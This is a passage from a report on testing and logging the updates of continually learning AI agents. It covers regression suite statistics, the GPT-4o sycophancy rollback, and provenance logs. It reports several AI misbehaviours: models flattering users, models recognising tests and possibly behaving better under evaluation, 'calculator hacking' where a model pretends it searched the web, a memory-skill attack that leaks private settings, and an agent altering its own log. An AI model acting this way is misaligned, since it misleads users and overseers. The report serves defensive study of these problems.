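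Minimax regret is attractive when nobody can defend a value for $p$, but it doesn't take account of evidence about $p$, even when that evidence is good. If the team had strong grounds to put $p$ at 0.05, the memory reader would have an expected value of 8.6, but the rule would still favour the suite because of an outcome with a one-in-twenty chance.

The team could also wait until the design is clear and then build the right specialised tool. It would get 9 under either design, minus any value lost through the delay. Waiting therefore beats the suite only if that loss is less than 3. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives is called option value, and it is greatest when the team is most uncertain. At $p = 0.2$, building the memory reader now has an expected value of 7.4, so waiting would be better only if the loss were less than 1.6.

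The downsides of delay include any harm that agents do before the tool is ready. People disagree about how large those downsides would be, as part of a wider dispute about whether to prepare before the capability exists.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, has a method called robust decision making for problems in which even the payoffs are guesses. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes these as situations of "deep uncertainty", where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how likely events are or how actions lead to consequences. Analysts start with a plan rather than a forecast, run it through hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. The planners then change the plan and repeat the process until they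 are satisfied with the trade-offs. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still gives the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

One of their examples is a water supplier in Southern California, whose 2005 plan for the next 25 years left out climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about climate, costs and how well the agency would carry it out. In nearly 120 of them, the total cost was at least 20% above the original best estimate. RAND varied six uncertain factors, and a combination of three accounted for the high costs: rainfall fell by at least 10%, a smaller share of it reached underground supplies, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

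The agency then considered which actions to take at once and which to put off. If it kept the same early actions but checked the gap between supply and demand every five years, and responded when the gap grew too large, the number of high-cost cases fell to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water early reduced it to 25. Most of the improvement therefore came from monitoring and adapting rather than from the extra early work.

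These results come from a simulation and depend on the agency having time to respond. A water shortage can develop over decades, but a company could move from text memory to weight updates in a single product release, which would leave a safety team much less time to adapt.

The team can test the payoff table the same way, by asking what would have to be true for the suite to be the wrong choice. Suppose a specialised tool were worth 3 under the wrong design, not 1, perhaps because building it taught the team something useful. At $p = 0.5$, each specialised tool would then have an expected value of 6, the same as the suite. At any other value of $p$, one of the specialised tools would be better than the suite. The case for the suite therefore depends heavily on how badly the specialised tools fail under the wrong design, and not only on the chance that they will be needed. Researchers could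 study that now by trying existing tools on experimental agents of the kind they weren't built for.

Lempert and colleagues show how much one such assumption can matter. When the US Congress was considering whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, two government bodies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND tried every level of compensation from nothing to full payment, and reported that almost any level above zero would have led those bodies to the opposite conclusion.

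### Why a mixture can do better

So far the team has had to spend its whole budget on one tool. Letting it split the budget doesn't necessarily help. If half the money buys half the value, no mix of tools has a higher expected value than the best single tool, and none has a lower maximum regret than the suite.

However, the first money spent on a tool often does more good than money added later. The first fifty tests in a regression suite would probably catch more problems than the next fifty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the budget buys two-thirds of a tool's value, and that the tools catch different problems, so their values add up. In the last row, the team spends half its money on the suite now and keeps the other half for whichever specialised tool it turns out to need. The delay reduces that tool's value by a third.

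| How the team spends its money | Value under memory | Value under weights | Expected value at $p = 0.5$ | Greatest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All on the suite | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Half on the suite, half on the memory reader | 10 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Half on each specialised tool | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Half on the suite now, half on a specialised tool later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The suite's greatest regret has risen from 3 to 4 because the team could now have got 10 by guessing the design correctly and splitting its money between the suite and the matching tool. A known oddity of minimax regret is that new options can change how the old ones compare, even if nobody chooses the new ones.

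Building the suite now and a specialised tool later does best on both measures. With the suite in place, holding back the other half is better than putting everything into the suite as long as the delay reduces the specialised tool's value by less than two-thirds. The limit was only one-third when the team waited with nothing in place. The water agency's adaptive plan had much the same structure, with some useful work early and the rest dependent on what happened.

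### What the payoffs leave out

The calculation for mixtures assumed that the tools catch different problems. Suppose a regression suite and a monitor each miss one harmful update in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one harmful update in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same updates, one in ten still gets through and the second tool adds nothing. Some overlap seems likely. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate today's monitors on the release version, so the monitors can all go wrong together once the system changes. A regression suite written at release has a similar weakness, because it can test only for failures that developers had thought of by then.

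The table's two columns also leave out agents that learn through both notes and weights. For such an agent, each specialised tool could be worth less than half its full value. A memory reader might find nothing wrong in the notes while the weights were changing for the worse, and the developer might stop looking after seeing the clean result.

The table also assumes that the team's choice doesn't affect $p$. But a good memory reader might make text memory more attractive to companies, because it would help them find and fix mistakes. If building the reader lowered $p$ from 0.5 to 0.3, its expected value would rise from 5 to 6.6, and it would beat the suite. A good weight-comparison tool might have the opposite effect, by making companies more comfortable with updates that people can't read. The table would still give that tool a 9, even if everyone would have been safer with text memory,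 because the payoffs measure how useful a tool is once a design exists, not how dangerous the design is.

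## Can a regression suite be run on every update?

A developer can run a regression suite on every update when many users share one model, and the suite will usually catch an update that makes some behaviour much worse. It is less likely to catch small changes that add up over weeks. Full testing also becomes impractical if every user has a separate learner. Cursor already tests each new version of Composer before release, even though its whole training loop takes only about five hours. The protection depends on which behaviours the suite covers and how often it tests each one.

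### How to build a suite

The developer first chooses which behaviours must not get worse. For the coding assistant that learned to leave generated files alone, these might include refusing to write malware, asking before it deletes files and admitting when a task has failed. The suite should also check that the assistant can still fix ordinary bugs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact suite built from the system's main uses and past failures.

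Each behaviour then needs test cases. A prompt is enough to test whether the assistant refuses to write malware. To test whether it deletes files without asking, the developer has to build a small task with a folder, some tools and a reason to tidy up. Real incidents make good tasks, but agents are hard to test because the same agent may take different steps each time. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) record a failed run, then replay some parts of it while running the others live. Their tests failed on faulty code and passed on repaired code for all six incidents. However, they simulated the model's replies, so the experiment tested changes to the software around a model, not changes to the model itself. To test a model that has learned something, the developer would run the model live and replay the tools' recorded responses, but these may not make sense if the model now does something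 different.

Test cases can also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a standard set of forbidden requests that recent models handled almost perfectly, so it was no longer useful for detecting small changes. OpenAI built a harder set from conversations resembling real use.

The results then need grading. A short program can check whether a file still exists, but judging flattery takes a person or another model. If the grader is a model, the developer should freeze it too, because a change in the grader can look like a change in the agent.

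The developer also has to decide how to group the results, because an overall average can hide a serious loss in one area, while a single failed test may be due to chance. *CASPER* (2026) favours judging groups of similar tests, called slices, and choosing which slices to run according to what has changed. In Henry's *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026), a small Llama model's overall score on scheduling problems fell from 41.7% to 36.1% after training, but its score on one level of difficulty fell from about two-thirds to zero. The experiment had a single training run and only a handful of problems per level, so it illustrates how an average can hide a loss but not how often this happens.

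Finally, the developer applies each update to a copy of the system, runs the suite on that copy with learning switched off, and releases the update to users only if the copy passes. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues for three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. A result is inconclusive when there are too few runs to tell a real change from noise. A developer who treats "inconclusive" as "pass" will approve many updates only because the test was too small.

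### How many runs does it take?

Suppose an agent deletes files without asking in 0.5% of test runs, and the developer wants to know if an update raises this to 1%. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the two failure rates. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed on each version is

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

Here $z_\alpha$ depends on how often the developer will tolerate a false alarm, and $z_\beta$ on how often the test should catch a real rise in the failure rate. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the rise, they are 1.645 and 0.842, which gives about 3,700 runs per version. Even then, the test will miss one in five updates that double the failure rate.

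An agent that updates every five hours goes through about 1,750 updates a year. Even if none of them did harm, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would block about 88. A suite with 20 such measures would raise about 1,750 false alarms a year, and the team would soon stop taking them seriously. Limiting the whole suite to one false alarm a year requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 35,000 for each test. That raises $z_\alpha$ to about 4.02 and the required sample to about 14,000 runs.

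Small changes are much more expensive to detect than large ones, because the difference between the rates is squared in the formula.

| Rise in failure rate | False alarms allowed | Runs per version |
|---|---|---:|
| 0.5% to 5% | 5% of tests | about 160 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 5% of tests | about 3,700 |
| 0.5% to 1% | one a year across 20 measures | about 14,000 |
| 0.5% to 0.6% | 5% of tests | about 68,000 |
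| 0.5% to 0.51% | 5% of tests | about 6.2 million |

If each of the 20 measures needs its own test cases, at 14,000 runs per measure, each update requires 280,000 runs. This assumes the developer has kept the previous version's results. The cost depends heavily on the task. Bhardwaj puts a complex agent run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so testing each update would cost at least $1.4 million. His own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each. At that price, testing would cost about $8,400 per update and nearly $15 million a year. A large AI company could pay that for a model that all its users share.

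Time could be a tighter limit than money. If each run took ten minutes, finishing 280,000 runs in five hours would require more than 9,000 agents working in parallel.

The developer can reduce the number of runs needed in two ways. The release snapshot never changes, so the developer can measure its failure rate once, precisely, and compare every later version with that figure. Detecting a rise from a known 0.5% to 1% takes about 1,600 runs, less than half as many as comparing two uncertain rates. The developer can also stop testing once the answer is clear, using a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. With the same 5% and 20% error rates, an update would pass after 310 runs without a failure and be blocked after five failures in the first 140 runs. An update that left the failure rate unchanged would need about 870 runs on average.

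Bhardwaj reports that early stopping reduced the number of runs by 78% in his experiments. He also claims savings of up to 100% from analysing recordings of past runs. Those recordings must come from the new version to show what an update changed, so this saving is mostly available after users have the update, when it is too late to block it. He tested his own tool, and nobody appears to have replicated the results.

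### Why slow drift passes every test

Suppose the failure rate starts at 0.5% and each update adds 0.01 percentage points. The rate would reach 1% after 50 updates, or about ten days, and about 18% after a year. Yet a test that compares each version only with the previous one, using 14,000 runs and the strict false-alarm limit, would have a better than 99% chance of passing all 50 updates.

Drug regulators call a version of this problem bio-creep. A new drug may win approval by being not much worse than the current one, and a series of such approvals can end with a drug considerably worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether medical software that keeps learning could deteriorate in the same way. They simulated several rules for approving updates automatically. One simple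 rule compared each update with the version in use, and another compared it with the first approved version. Performance regularly deteriorated when a rule didn't control the errors that build up over repeated tests.

Comparing updates with the release snapshot catches the drift described above. By the fiftieth update, the two differ by half a percentage point, which a 14,000-run test has an 80% chance of detecting. But this comparison can miss a regression that undoes earlier improvement. If learning had cut the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, an update that pushed it back up to 0.5% would look no worse than the release snapshot, even though users would see five times as many failures as the day before. A suite should therefore compare each update with both the release snapshot and the previous version.

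Feng and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that an update is no worse than the reference by more than a fixed margin, and better on at least one measure. An ordinary regression test approves an update unless there is evidence of harm. Their more careful rules limit the expected number of bad approvals over the whole series of updates. In simulations, these rules controlled deterioration without blocking many useful improvements.

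*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the guaranteed error limits hold only if patients and data stay the same over time. An agent's users change what they ask for, partly because the agent has changed, so a developer shouldn't expect these limits to hold exactly.

### What happened with GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had done well in most of its tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened. The company trained and tested this ordinary update before releasing it, so the case shows how pre-release testing can fail even when developers have time for it.

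The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

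OpenAI had tested the model in four main ways. It ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. It ran safety tests, mostly for harm that a malicious user might cause, but also of answers about subjects such as suicide and health. Expert staff talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the older version.

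None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

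OpenAI had good numbers for the update, but a few people felt vaguely uncomfortable about it. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured whether people liked the model's answers, which the update had partly trained the model to achieve. An agent that learns from its users will have the same problem if the developer also judges its updates by user satisfaction.

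The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from that week, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

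OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to let some users volunteer for an earlier testing phase, and to explain the known limitations of even small updates.

By August OpenAI had an offline test for sycophancy that used a fixed set of messages. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced both the reward and the test score, the model may have learned to write answers that the grader scores well, which would make the drop in sycophancy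 look larger than it was.

On OpenAI's harder safety tests, the new model also produced statistically significantly more forbidden content than GPT-4o in two categories, threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI released it anyway, having judged the sexual content to be of low severity, and said it would work on both problems. So even a statistically significant regression doesn't necessarily stop a release. A gate that runs every five hours would need rules for such cases in advance, since people might not have time to review the outputs and argue about them.

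Developers should also run new tests on old versions. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new sets of tests, including one for emotional reliance, and compared the new version with the one from August. OpenAI could not have made that comparison if it had deleted the August version.

### When the agent learns the test

A suite becomes less informative as the developer reuses it. Suppose it blocks four out of five bad updates, and the developer responds to each failure by adjusting the training slightly and trying again. If ten attempts are all equally bad, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pass. This can happen without anyone cheating, because an automated learner that retries after every failure would do it by default.

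Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied this problem in their 2015 work on the "reusable holdout". A holdout is data that a researcher keeps aside to check a finding. Every time the researcher looks at the holdout result and changes the analysis, a little information about the holdout leaks into the work. The reusable holdout method reduces the leak by limiting what the researcher sees. If the result on the holdout is close to the result on the ordinary data, the researcher sees only the ordinary result. If the two differ, the researcher sees the holdout result with random noise added. This lets the researcher use the holdout for many more questions, though not an unlimited number.

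A developer could apply the same idea to a regression suite by telling the training team only whether an update passed, adding noise near the threshold and limiting retries. It could also keep replacing old prompts with new ones. Feng and colleagues avoid much of the problem by testing each update only on data collected after it was proposed.

A model can also do well on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of the records from real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

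A model that can recognise a test when asked may still behave the same way during one. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 14% of samples. Apollo Research could not rule out that this awareness made the model behave better, but it found no consistent link between awareness and deception within individual test environments.

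Test recognition is a particular problem for a suite that compares versions, because it can change from one version to the next. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI reported in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that one stage of training for the o3 model raised how often it said it was in an alignment test from 2% to 20.6%, although that stage trained capabilities and contained no alignment tests. If a learning agent's failure rate fell while its test recognition rose, the developer couldn't easily tell whether the agent had become safer or only better at spotting tests. Measuring recognition at every update, alongside the other behaviours, would therefore help.

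### Finding failures that nobody wrote a test for

The GPT-4o suite missed sycophancy because it had no test for it. Developers can fill such gaps by having another AI model look for problems. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, gives an "auditor" model a short description of something to investigate. The auditor invents a situation, plays the user and the tools, and adapts its approach over many turns. A third model then grades the transcript. A developer can try a new idea in minutes, without building a task by hand.

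An auditor's conversations vary from run to run, so it may find more problems only because it searched differently. It makes sense to let auditors explore and then turn each confirmed failure into a fixed test.

Williams and colleagues instead used real conversations with an earlier model. They removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real use. Each new batch of conversations also gives the developer fresh test cases, which makes overfitting harder.

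The tests covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the results were useful but uneven. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed substantially between models, replay usually predicted correctly whether it would rise or fall. For such changes in the kinds that OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts also covered, replay was right 92% of the time, against 54% for those prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This was 21 times as common after release as replay had predicted, mainly because the test setup didn't fully match the real product.

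An automated audit of the replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common problem, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit.

Replay is harder with agents, whose tools can change files or send messages. Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the tools, giving it access to the original run, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses. A second model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Outside auditors don't usually have a company's conversations, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026) suggest in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that public chat collections can partly substitute for them.

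Neither method is good at finding very rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a million replays. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, search for rare failures directly. Their program follows many of the actions an agent might take from the same prompt, including unlikely ones, and concentrates on paths that look dangerous. It found unsafe behaviour that ordinary tests missed. They allowed up to ten minutes for each of 72 prompts, or at most 12 hours of computing per model. One shared model could be tested this way every night, though 72 prompts cover very few situations.

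### Testing a million learners

If each of a million users had a separate learner that updated every five hours, the learners would update about 1.75 billion times a year. Testing one behaviour 3,700 times after each update would take 6.5 trillion runs a year, which would cost $65 billion at one cent per run, and would produce about 88 million false alarms. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest forecasting how learners will change instead of constantly retesting them, but there are also cheaper ways to test.

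One option is to split the tests into tiers, with a quick suite that checks only for severe damage after every update and larger suites that run nightly or weekly. For example, if an agent normally fails 0.5% of tests, a quick suite of 300 tests could block any update with seven or more failures. It would catch a rise to 5% about 99% of the time and cause only one or two false alarms a year for each learner. But it would catch a rise to 1% only about 3% of the time, so the larger suites would have to catch slow drift. Even 300 runs per update is too many for a million separate learners, so tiers help most when users share a model or a few versions of it.

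With many separate learners, the developer can test a sample. Suppose 10,000 of the million learners now fail half the time, while the rest still fail 0.5% of the time. The average failure rate rises to about 1%. If the developer gives one test to each of 3,700 randomly chosen learners, it should see about 37 failures instead of the usual 18 or 19. It can then give each learner that failed another 20 tests. The damaged learners will each fail about ten, and the others will fail almost none. This takes about 4,400 runs in total.

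The developer learns from this that about 1% of learners have a serious problem, and may find the cause by studying the damaged ones it has found. It still doesn't know which other learners are damaged, and there are about 10,000 of them. Sampling is also poor at finding rare problems. If only 100 of the million learners had gone wrong, the developer would need to sample about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including one. A targeted attack on a few important users could easily go unnoticed.

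A third approach is to test a learner when it has changed a lot. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on how far a deployed model can move from the version that evaluators tested, with automatic re-evaluation if it exceeds them. It is hard to find a measure of change that takes little compute and tracks safety. A large change in the weights might only teach the agent a new programming language, while a small one might remove its refusals. In the customer-service simulation by Shao and colleagues, a single well-rated refund sharply changed the agent's behaviour.

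The Oxford Martin piece suggests looking inside the model for the structures that produce refusals and checking whether they survive each update. If 50 such structures controlled refusal, checking them might take much less work than trying thousands of prompts. But the tools to do this reliably on a changing model don't exist yet.

These schemes partly cover each other's gaps. A developer could test a random sample of learners every day, add any learner that has changed unusually fast, and always include learners with access to money, private data or critical systems. The random sample matters even when the triggers seem good, because only random testing can reveal what the triggers miss.

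### When the update is a memory entry

Agents that learn through external memory may save dozens of notes a day, far more often than a company would retrain a model. But each note usually affects only the requests for which the agent retrieves it, so a developer can test a note with very little compute by giving the agent the same requests with and without it.

Suppose the agent retrieves a note for one request in a thousand, and the note makes it fail on half of those requests. The overall failure rate rises only from 0.5% to about 0.55%, and a general suite would need about 260,000 runs per version to detect that reliably. If the developer tests only requests that retrieve the note, ten runs should produce about five failures.

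The developer therefore needs a way to find the requests that would retrieve each new note. It could search old requests for matches or have a model write new ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends rerunning a fixed suite after any major update to the documents a system consults or any change to how it ranks them. It doesn't address single notes, and there seems to be little published work on testing them one at a time.

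Targeted tests will miss a note's effects on unrelated work. Mao and colleagues found that mistaken claims in memory also affected an agent's answers on other subjects, so the developer should test some requests that seem unrelated to the note. OpenAI reported that user memory sometimes worsened the effects of GPT-4o's sycophancy, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. A test on an account with an empty memory would miss such effects.

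The suite also has to run with the agent's real memory loaded, or it will only test the release snapshot again. It should use a temporary copy of that memory, so that the agent doesn't save lessons from the tests. Using real memory raises a privacy problem when it includes notes about a user's health or work. The developer could run the tests automatically inside the user's account and collect only the scores, but its staff would have trouble finding out why a test failed.

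Notes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent might have one note that the manager approves urgent payments by email and another that payments to a certain supplier are always urgent. There are almost 125,000 pairs among 500 notes, too many to test after every change. The developer can test each new note with the notes the agent tends to retrieve alongside it, and run the full suite on the whole memory less often.

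## What should a log of updates record, and what can it reveal?

A regression suite can show that an agent has started to misbehave, but it rarely shows why. To find the cause, developers need a provenance log, which records what changed in each update, when, from which experience and by whose authority. If the agent learns through external memory, developers can usually use the log to trace a bad habit to the conversation that caused it. This is harder if the agent learns through its weights, because the log may list thousands of possible causes, and the methods for choosing between them are still unreliable.

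The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring detailed logs of what AI systems learn after release. It points out that when such a system causes harm, the cause could be its original training, something it learned later, or a combination of the two. Without a record of the later learning, these causes would be very hard to tell apart.

### What to write down

The notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues already covers much of what a log entry needs: the state before the update, the input, the output, the feedback and the resulting state. A developer would also want to record who allowed the change and how the new version did in tests.

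The two invented entries below cover the coding assistant's note about generated files and a nightly training run on a model that many users share. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, so the hash can identify an exact version of the file.

| Field | Saved note | Nightly training run |
|---|---|---|
| State before | Memory version 212, release 3.0 weights | Weights version 118 (hash 51aa…), no memory |
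| Change | New note: "Files in this folder are generated. Edit the template." | Weights version 119 (hash b07d…), with a saved copy |
| Source experiences | Session 903, turns 14 to 16 | 41,200 sessions, listed in a separate file with its own hash |
| Feedback | A correction from the user | A score for each session, and the version of the scoring program |
| Models that generated the data | The assistant itself | Version 117 wrote 90% of the answers and another company's model wrote 10%; prompts attached |
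| Authority | The assistant may save notes without asking; this one may guide edits in this project only | Standing rule for nightly runs; a named engineer approved the current reward |
| Time | 3 March, 14:07 | 4 March, 02:00 to 05:10 |
| Test results | Ten requests that retrieve the note, with and without it: no new failures | Passed against version 118 and the release snapshot |
| Decision | Saved | Released at the second attempt |

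The log's record of an agent's state before an update has to include both weights and memory. A hash can confirm which file an agent used but can't recreate it, so a developer who wants to examine old weights has to keep the files too.

Chen and colleagues distinguish the updates an agent proposes from the one it commits, and count making no update as an option. A log should keep the rejected proposals, because a list of released versions would not show how many attempts an update took to pass its tests. Rejected proposals also help show which kinds of update tend to be selected. An agent that keeps its notes about finishing tasks but discards its notes about refusing them may be developing a problem, even if each saved note looks fine.

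Chen and colleagues also distinguish permission to store something from permission to let it influence actions. An assistant might reasonably be allowed to save a supplier's email about urgent payments but not to treat it as an instruction to pay. If the agent later turns the email into a payment procedure, the log should record that as a new update, which needs its own permission.

Some updates have no source experiences to list because they involve no training data. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fixed a flaw in a small language model by changing its weights directly, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. The Rio Times reports that Astra edited 0.016% of the weights and raised the small model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The log entry for such a change would have to contain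 the edit itself, the name of the model that made it and the instructions that model had received.

### Protecting the log from tampering

An agent that can edit its own log could hide a mistake, and so could an employee or an intruder. Digital signatures help reveal such edits. The program that writes the log signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry came from that program and hasn't changed since. The secret key has to stay out of the agent's reach, or the agent could sign false entries.

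Signatures alone don't stop someone from deleting an entry, so each entry should also include the hash of the one before it. If $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$ and $H$ is the function that calculates hashes, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i).$$

Changing or removing entry 40 changes $h_{40}$ and every hash after it. Someone who controlled the whole log and its key could recalculate them all, so the developer should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor, who would notice if the history changed. Web browsers rely on a similar scheme called Certificate Transparency, which uses public logs that only accept additions to make it hard to issue a fraudulent website certificate unnoticed.

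The same tools can protect the model files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has released software for signing models, and a server can refuse to load weights without a valid signature. This guards against someone swapping the file, but it doesn't show that the weights are safe or that the log describes their training accurately. With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes check how a program was made by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing hashes. That rarely works for a large model, because parallel chips may add numbers in a different order each time. This changes the resulting weights slightly, and even a slight change produces a completely different hash.

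### Following a note back to its source

In Mao and colleagues' attack on saved skills, an innocent request made an agent leak private settings. With a memory log, an investigator can look up the skill that the agent followed and find the earlier session in which a user had the agent save it.

An investigator can trace a harmful action to a note only if the developer logs when the agent reads notes as well as when it writes them. An agent may have hundreds of notes, and the investigator needs to know which were in the context window when it acted. Even then, a note's presence doesn't prove that it caused the action. The investigator can test this by running the request several times each with and without the note. If the harm continues without the note, the cause is probably in the weights, the request or another note.

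A log can also help people find mistakes made in writing a note. Someone who has the original conversation can easily see if a note gives a user's claim more authority than the user did. But if an agent merges twenty notes into a summary without recording which ones, no one can trace the summary back to them, so each summary should list every note that went into it. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well anyone can repair summaries derived from a bad note.

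### Finding the cause in the weights

For an agent that learns through weight updates, the log and a set of snapshots can at least narrow the search to one update. If the behaviour changed once and stayed changed, the developer can test the snapshot from halfway through the period, see which half contains the change, and repeat on that half. If the agent updates every five hours, searching a year of updates would take 11 rounds of tests. This method doesn't work for slow drift, because no single update caused the change.

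It is harder to find out which of the 41,200 sessions in that update contributed to the behaviour. Leaving out each session in turn, retraining and checking whether the behaviour disappears would take 41,200 training runs. Each test would also need repeating, because results differ by chance between runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to check the effects of removing 50 examples from the training data of GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards.

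Influence functions are a way to estimate the answer without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that they calculate how the model would respond if one training example counted very slightly more. Let $L(z)$ be the model's loss on a training example $z$, which is high when the model predicts that example badly. Let $q$ be the behaviour under investigation, such as an answer that approves an unreasonable refund. If there are $n$ training examples, removing $z$ changes the loss on $q$ by roughly

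$$\Delta L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The gradients $\nabla L(q)$ and $\nabla L(z)$ describe how each loss responds to small changes in the weights, and $H_\theta$ describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. A large positive result means that removing $z$ would make the bad answer less likely, so $z$ may have helped cause it.

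The formula assumes that training has stopped at a low point where the loss curves upward in every direction, which is usually not true of neural networks. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that their loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, and that developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling. It also warns that examples can have effects only as a group. A thousand conversations might together teach an agent to flatter people, even if removing any one of them would change nothing.

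For neural networks, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) treats an influence score as a measure of how the trained model responds to extra weight on an example, not as a direct prediction of how the model would behave if retrained without that example. A developer investigating an incident usually wants that prediction. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies have found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's training data. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model generates its own examples during training, so removing an early one would change the later ones.

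So influence scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist, which a developer should then check by retraining. Checking groups takes much less compute than checking single examples. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) measures the effect of a whole data source by leaving it out and retraining, and uses influence scores only as a supplement. If the log divides the night's data into ten sources, such as ten customers or ten types of task, ten extra runs would test them all. With a continual learner, each run can start from the previous night's snapshot instead of repeating the model's entire training.

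### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search for the cause of a learned habit. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the investigators to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

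Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for only 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which partly explained this. To find out whether training had made it worse, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words.

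But goblins also turned up when nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the words over the course of training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although it had applied the reward only with them. It thinks that the habit then fed on itself. The model produced more goblins, some of its answers became examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model learned from those. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

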